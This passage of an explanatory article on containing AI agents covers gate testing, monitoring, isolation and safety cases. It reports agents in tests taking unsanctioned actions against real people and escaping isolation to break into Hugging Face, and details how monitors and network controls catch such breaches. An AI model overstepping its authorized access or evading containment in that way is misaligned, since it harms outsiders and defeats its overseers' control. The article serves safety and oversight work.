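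The 100% figure applies only to runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether models. According to the paper, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require someone or something to judge their content, for example to recognise malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Another 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena use background processes or databases. Tether can block background processes and databases, which preserves the guarantee but would presumably stop much normal software work.

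The 4.7% is probably optimistic, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. As with other replays, the results don't show how an agent would react to a block.

The invoice assistant can avoid most of this difficulty by not having a shell.

### Does the running system match the design?

A system that meets every condition on paper can still violate one when it runs. Suppose an engineer raises the payment limit to 50,000 euros for a test and forgets to change it back. The written policy still gives the limit as 2,000 euros, so reviewing the policy won't reveal the mistake.

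The company can test the live gate every morning by proposing a payment of 2,001 euros to another of its own accounts, which it has put on the supplier list. The gate should refuse. If it doesn't, the money stays within the company, and somebody can stop the assistant before it opens the mail. Each rule needs a test like this, and the company should repeat the tests after every update.

In a large organisation, the configuration changes constantly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, cites an OpenAI security engineer as saying that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments. Any of these changes could reopen a path that the design had closed.

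### Missing boundaries and failed boundaries

In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened because their internet access was much wider than the scope of the task. AISI had deliberately given the agents this access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and its *Incident Report* stresses that they did not escape from their test environment.

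The incident shows what an agent may do when only its own judgement keeps it in scope. It is not evidence that gates fail, because there was no boundary between these agents and the outside world. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it. One model took 17 of the 19 actions, and AISI warns against generalising about frequency from so few events under unusual conditions.

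In two incidents at OpenAI, existing boundaries failed to contain AI systems. In July, agents being tested left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the boundary did not control every path out. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet because the running configuration did not match the design, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

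### What developers changed

AISI used to allow internet access by default in this kind of test, but now requires a justification for it in each evaluation. It is building finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. It also recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond what it was authorized to do, and limit in advance what it could do.

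After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the jobs individually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of jobs that run untrusted code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It also designed the network so that one compromised component doesn't by itself give access to the internet, which means the guarantee no longer depends on every component working perfectly.

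OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the September incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

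The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI expanded the system after learning from that incident. Even so, half an hour is early enough to stop an attack that takes more than a day. It is too late to stop a bank transfer, so such monitoring can't replace a gate for the invoice assistant.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it also has its own models search for weaknesses in the isolation. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says these models found flaws, which it used to strengthen its defences, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They may still have found a route that was difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would have detected. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October.

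InfoCom also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubted before the change that such isolation would be worth the burden on a company acting alone. He argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them. OpenAI plans to restore broader access once its safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it hasn't said what improvements that would take.

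### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible, but it would still expect a safety case to give a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

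For the invoice assistant, the main claim could be that it never pays out more than 5,000 euros a day and never pays anyone who isn't on the supplier list. The five conditions would be the supporting claims, each with its own evidence. The proof about the running total would support the claim about the daily limit. The test with the gate switched off would support the claim that no path bypasses the gate. This structure shows clearly which parts have a proof and which have only passed tests.

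On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases a long-term aim, because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

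The documentation would cover the model's training, isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary in Chinese by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, as it would after an error in a gate that fails closed.

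The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new vulnerability. This is arguably the most useful part for other deployments, because a safety case describes a system at one point in time, and a new tool or a changed network setting can make it wrong. If the assistant's tools change or the bank statement contains an unexplained payment, the finance manager could suspend the assistant until someone has repeated the relevant tests.

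The September guidelines cover only this type of training, as The Indian Express notes, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The people with a veto are senior staff at the company that wants to train the model, although the guidelines give auditors enough access to check the case. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

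OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards under which every company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the first level's criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.
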